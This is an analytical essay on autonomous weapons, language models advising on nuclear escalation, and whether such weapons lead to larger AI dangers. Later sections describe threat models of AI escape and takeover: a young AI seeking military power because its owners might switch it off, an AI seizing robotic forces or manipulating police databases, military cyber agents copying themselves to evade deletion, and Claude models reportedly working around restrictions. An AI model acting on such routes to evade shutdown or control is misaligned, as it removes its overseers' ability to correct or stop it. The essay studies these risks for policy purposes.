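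Models also differ when the decision concerns autonomous weapons. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on such weapons or deploy them quickly, while a rival makes the same choice. Each country is better off deploying, whatever its rival chooses, but both are worse off if both deploy than if both accept limits. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended deployment. In 490 dilemmas with this structure, Claude chose the action that was best for both sides together 98 per cent of the time, and Grok 2 per cent. A minister might reasonably distrust both models, because Claude would almost never prepare for a rival who cheats and Grok would almost never accept a deal.

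### Whether such games predict decisions

Payne's games were artificial in ways that encouraged escalation. The scenarios gave some leaders unpredictable or risk-loving personalities. Every game had a winner and a loser, so a model that made a concession might have been playing badly. People also take more risks in a game than they would with real cities at stake, and Payne had no human players to compare with the models. He describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and says no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. War on the Rocks argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players before drawing conclusions from their games.

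AI Frontiers doubts that leaders would hand nuclear decisions to AI. It argues that no political leader would give up the most important decision of their life, that enemies could manipulate the data an AI relied on, and that there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers from which an AI could learn. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

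These are good reasons to doubt that a government will let a chatbot control its missiles, but weaker reasons to ignore the studies, because a model can influence a decision without making it. Elbaum and Panter report that American officials already use language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. If a model drafts five options for a general and one is a nuclear threat, the general may take that threat more seriously than if nobody had listed it. The games don't measure how often this would change a decision, but they show that the list would depend on the choice of model, the wording of the question and chance.

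### Advisers, weapons and nuclear launch

A model that only advises a leader is a decision-support system, like the software that recommends targets, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect it. Payne's results also don't help predict how a drone's narrow recognition software would behave. A language model would become part of an autonomous weapon only if an army let it send commands to weapons without a person in between.

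An AI that only gives advice can still be dangerous through the people who listen to it. RAND pointed out that an AI with no connection to nuclear launchers could still advise people on escalation. Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that tools which replace human empathy, creativity and critical thinking in strategic decisions would be fundamentally destabilising. The argument is less convincing for tools that only inform human judgement, but an official with eight minutes to decide may be unable to keep a tool's advice from replacing their own judgement.

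Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list them as the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on this principle in November 2024, and an American defence law for fiscal year 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop. The other two states are Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea, where a 2022 law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not specify whether "automatic" refers to a machine or to officers with standing orders.

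No outsider can inspect a launch system to check these pledges. Governments give up little by making them, because few leaders want to give this power away, but the pledges would still make it more embarrassing for a later leader to do so. They also cover only the final decision. A president could keep full authority over the launch while AI sorts the warning data, estimates the enemy's intentions and drafts the options, and the pledges don't guarantee enough time to question any of it.

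## Whether autonomous weapons are a first step to larger AI dangers

Pledges to keep people in charge of nuclear launches are meant to prevent nuclear war, which governments have feared since the 1940s. Many AI researchers worry more that highly capable AI will escape human control or let a few people rule everyone else. They disagree about whether autonomous weapons are a step towards those dangers or a distraction from them.

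### Two senses of "early"

AI researchers campaigned against autonomous weapons before they campaigned publicly on most other AI dangers. In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter calling for a ban. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the first signatories. By the following January, 3,037 researchers had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) shows 34,378 signatures in total.

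The letter said that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", which has proved about right. It predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no rare materials and any major military power could mass-produce them. Its signatories feared an arms race, killings by terrorists and warlords, and a public backlash that would deprive people of the benefits of AI. The letter did not mention superintelligence, and the idea that these weapons lead to something worse comes mostly from other writing.

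The danger is also early because it needs only narrow AI, meaning software that does one kind of task. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that this danger requires fewer assumptions about future technology than the danger from superintelligence, and is therefore nearer. That is a good reason to expect the harm sooner, but it is not evidence of how large the harm will be.

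### Which catastrophes come at which stage

In their 2018 paper *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger tried to list the ways AI could end civilisation. They sorted these by how powerful the AI is and by who causes the disaster, since a careless general and a hostile machine call for different precautions. They argue that different catastrophes dominate at each level of power.

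| Stage | What the AI can do | Some catastrophes they list |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | One kind of task, such as driving a car or guiding a drone | Swarms of killer drones, or a wrong command to a robotic army |
| Young AI | Slightly more than people can, while improving itself | An AI that kills people to gain power, or blackmails the world with a doomsday weapon |
| Mature AI | Rule the earth | An AI that pursues a worthless goal at humanity's expense, or a cold war between two AIs |

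Autonomous weapons belong mainly to the narrow AI stage. Turchin and Denkenberger expected drones at that stage mainly to make the world less stable. Weapons also matter at the next stage, when a young AI would need to act quickly because its owners might switch it off or a rival AI might overtake it. It would therefore have a reason to seek military power whatever its final goal, even a benevolent one.

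The dates for these stages come from a 2017 survey of AI researchers. On that timeline, machines such as autonomous military drones could appear as early as 2024, the year of the reported test near Bakhmut. The survey's respondents gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2061, which now looks much too late. If the stages are only a few years apart, armies will have less time to build up robotic forces before a more capable AI exists, and governments will have less time to learn from the first stage.

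Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* uses a different order, with biological weapons and cyberattacks first because they depend more on software. Autonomous drones come in an intermediate group, along with automated command and faster weapons research. Martin was ranking threats to humanity's long-term future, using rough judgements. The two orders are compatible, because drones can reach the battlefield early and still be slow to threaten civilisation.

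### The case that weapons are a distraction

Turchin reports that some people in AI safety regard autonomous weapons as a distraction from self-improving AI. One of them, Bogosian, argued in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017) that people worried about AI should not put effort into a ban.

They argue partly that the weapons can kill only a limited number of people. A drone stops when its battery or ammunition runs out, and the survivors can rebuild, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong aims might leave no survivors. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years at most. They judge that drone swarms are unlikely to cause one soon, because production is limited and existing weapons of mass destruction can kill that many people at lower cost. They worry more about AI in and around nuclear forces.

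The argument about production has weakened. If three in four drones failed and each of the others killed one person, a million deaths would take about three months of Russian and Ukrainian production. The comparison with existing weapons still holds. Much also depends on the threshold for catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of humanity, and killing that many people would take 200 years at the same rate.

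Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replies that most of the deaths would come from wars the weapons cause. If replacing soldiers with machines saves 50,000 lives in a war, and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, then the machines cause more deaths than they prevent, on average, if they raise the chance of nuclear war by more than one in 20,000. This is a good answer to anyone who counts only the people drones kill directly. But by the same arithmetic, the machines save lives overall if they lower the chance of nuclear war even slightly, and the evidence on escalation doesn't settle whether they raise or lower it.

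The other argument is that the technical problems differ. Grey and Segerie class autonomous weapons as misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, rather than misalignment, in which the AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. A drone that attacks a bus because it looks like a truck needs better recognition software, whereas a misaligned AI might recognise the bus and attack it anyway. Turchin and Denkenberger add that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on narrow AI, which depends mainly on people.

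Autonomous weapons and general AI do share some problems, however. Aguirre points out that a weapon able to refuse an order may refuse the wrong one, while a weapon that always obeys will carry out a massacre if its commander orders it. Designers of general AI also have to choose whether their systems can refuse orders. Both weapons and general AI can also behave unpredictably in conditions their makers did not test. Work on these problems could help with superintelligence, but work on telling tractors from tanks probably won't.

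It is hard to tell whether campaigns against weapons have drawn effort away from superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which circulated the 2015 letter, also published one in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That letter has 31,810 signatures, nearly as many as the weapons letter. The institute might have done more on general AI if it had ignored weapons, but it clearly kept the larger danger in mind.

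### Rivalry and caution

Competition to build autonomous weapons might make governments less careful with AI in general, even if the weapons themselves have limited effects. A government that believes it is losing a race may treat every safety test as a delay. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that AI researchers will exchange ideas less freely, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to find faults in a system.

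The link between autonomous weapons and larger AI dangers is plausible but weaker than campaigners suggest. The recognition software in a drone has little in common with the large general models that worry most safety researchers. The companies that build those models compete for customers and investment, and would do so even without military demand for drones. Autonomous weapons therefore add to an AI race that has other causes.

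The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence that military demand affects general AI, but it was about what the military could do with Claude, not how carefully Anthropic trained or tested it. Armies also have reason to be careful, since a faulty weapon may kill the soldiers who launched it. Maas and colleagues expect that conspicuous accidents with early systems could reduce military enthusiasm.

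A country already at war may be less patient. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how civil wars, proxy wars and other wars that are not between great powers could raise the risks from AI. It includes wars between a great power and a weaker country, such as the war in Ukraine. The paper cites a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

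Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars could lead to a war between great powers. They estimate the risk by multiplying the number of smaller wars by the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that come close to a direct clash, and the share of those that diplomacy fails to calm. They give no numbers, but as an illustration, suppose there are 60 wars in a year, 10 per cent draw in rival great powers, and 5 per cent of those approach a clash. If diplomacy succeeds nine times in ten, the risk is about 3 per cent a year. If it succeeds eight times in ten, the risk doubles. A small loss of time or trust could therefore raise the risk a great deal, and Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to reduce both, by speeding up decisions and producing convincing false information.

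They also expect these wars to make terrorism more dangerous because people will learn to use new weapons in them. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels have since reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. But most of the rise came before those reports, and Kempkey and colleagues say that, so far, human skill has spread rather than AI.

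Kempkey and colleagues describe their argument about loss of control as their most speculative. They suggest that a government losing a war might deploy a powerful AI before testing it properly, give it the work of officials who were needed elsewhere, and be unable to notice or stop a failure during the fighting. The war in Ukraine provides some support, because jamming and a shortage of soldiers pushed both armies towards drones that choose their own targets. But those drones run narrow software, and the argument depends on weaker states or armed groups obtaining far more capable systems. Kempkey and colleagues concede that war could also make leaders warier of weapons they can't predict.

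### Seizing a robotic army

Large robotic forces might also make it easier to seize control of a country. Russell's point that machines don't disobey orders out of mercy applies to coups as well as repression, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how. By contrast, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024 (Forethought, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*).

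In Forethought's example, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers because a foreign rival is arming. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, and they must also follow the law, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. If he later gives an illegal order, some of them may carry it out. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into the software before the army buys it. The plotters would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

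Such a coup would take much more than today's weapons. Forethought is describing machines that fully replace soldiers, while a small exploding drone can kill a minister but can't guard government buildings or arrest judges. The danger also depends less on whether a machine selects its own targets than on how many people must cooperate. If one operator can control 100 armed machines, a force of 10,000 needs only 100 operators, even if they approve every shot. A plotter might well find 100 loyal people. A rule requiring human approval therefore gives less protection against a coup as each operator controls more machines.

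Forethought suggests that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Both measures would also make it harder for an AI to seize these systems. But an AI might not need to seize existing forces. Turchin notes that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to develop the theory of AI takeover, assumed that a superintelligence could create its own military forces once it had worked out how proteins fold. AI can now predict the shapes of most proteins, but nobody has yet used that ability to create military forces. Turchin argues that a weaker AI would lack the time to build its own forces and would use existing ones.

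Existing robots therefore matter most for an AI of middling ability. They add little for an AI that could win without them, and nothing for one that can't break into military networks. To give an invented example, robotic armies might raise a middling AI's chance of success from 5 to 20 per cent, but a superintelligence's only from 95 to 97 per cent. Someone who expects AI to pass through the middle range in a few weeks has less reason to worry about robots than someone who expects it to take ten years.

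The AI would also have to keep the army running. Small drones need charged batteries, new explosives and repairs, which people now provide. The AI might find it easier to work through people from the start. Police officers already arrest drivers because a database shows a warrant, so an AI that controlled the database could have people arrested without using robots. But some of the people it relied on might notice and refuse. Robotic forces would remove that protection, and a human plotter would want them for the same reason.

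### Weapons made of software

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that people who worry about losing control of military AI have concentrated on the wrong weapons. A physical weapon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so they compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident. A military cyber agent, an AI that plans and carries out attacks on computer networks by itself, needs none of these. If it could copy itself to computers in many countries, its owners might never be sure they had deleted every copy.

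Dubber and Lazar expect governments to build such agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening to cut these off gives even a small country some power over a large one. A government might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership. In 2025, they found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and thought the main remaining obstacle was combining existing tools into a reliable system.

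Dubber and Lazar dispute the objection that such an agent would be too fragile to survive without help. They argue that computer networks are easier for software to understand than a battlefield, because data travels in standard formats. Two simple self-copying programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage, though neither could adapt. Dubber and Lazar also doubt that large AI models would be easy to notice as they moved, because thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from well-defended companies before anyone noticed.

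These answers show more convincingly that an agent could spread than that it could keep working. WannaCry and NotPetya were tiny programs that could run on an ordinary office computer, while a large model needs expensive chips that their owners tend to watch. Dubber and Lazar accept that splitting a model among distant machines would make it slow, but treat this as an engineering problem. The incidents in which Claude models worked around restrictions make the argument more credible than it was in 2025, but they don't show an agent surviving after its owners try to shut it down.

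Dubber and Lazar are probably right about control. Thousands of drones with the same flaw could do terrible damage, but most would run out of power within hours. The comparison between drones and cyberattacks is less clear for deaths, because explosive drones are built to kill, while cyberattacks kill mostly by disrupting things such as hospitals and water supplies. The recommended defences include manual controls and paper records, which would also help against ordinary hackers and accidents.

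The American directive and the CCW paragraph wouldn't do much about cyber agents either, given what each leaves out. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a separate ban would work, because a government that revealed its methods of attack to inspectors would make those methods useless, and because stolen code spreads much more easily than nuclear material.

### A treaty as practice

Aguirre's third argument is that negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons would give governments practice for a harder negotiation. They may one day have to agree on limits for AI far more capable than anything in a drone, and they would have to do so as rivals, in secret and in a hurry, with their armed forces involved. When he made the argument, three years after "Slaughterbots", he thought weapons were an unusually good place to start, because most AI researchers opposed them, the public disliked them and few companies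 had much to lose.

A sceptic replied at the time that agreement would become harder as the weapons became more useful, and that defence companies would then resist it. The weapons have since become more useful and agreement harder, as Ukraine's argument from self-defence shows. The sceptic also asked what anyone had learned about controlling advanced AI from the ban on anti-personnel mines. Aguirre preferred the treaty banning biological weapons as a precedent, and thought an agreement on something armies cared little about would prove nothing.

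Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) reported that countries had failed to agree on a ban at the UN, and the talks of November 2026 again ended without a decision to negotiate binding rules. These failures are only weak evidence about other AI agreements. An observer might start by giving the great powers an even chance of being able to agree on advanced AI. Under a consensus rule, weapons talks might fail 90 per cent of the time if the powers can agree on advanced AI, and 98 per cent if they cannot. Failure should then lower the observer's estimate only from 50 to 48 per cent, while success would have raised it to 83 per cent.

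Advanced AI could also be easier to regulate than autonomous weapons in some ways. Inspectors can't count autonomous drones if only a software update makes them autonomous, but the largest AI models need enormous datacentres that are difficult to hide and that only a few companies and countries can build. An AI that escapes control also threatens its owner, unlike a drone that works as intended, so each government has a selfish reason to want limits. However, this will motivate leaders only if they believe the danger is real. Regulating datacentres may also not be enough, because copying a finished model is far easier than building a datacentre.

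A treaty on autonomous weapons would be poor practice for an agreement on advanced AI if Russia, China and the United States refused to join, because they are among the countries whose agreement would matter most. The talks have been more useful as a warning of how long negotiations can take. They have gone on for twelve years, and an agreement on advanced AI that took as long would probably come too late.
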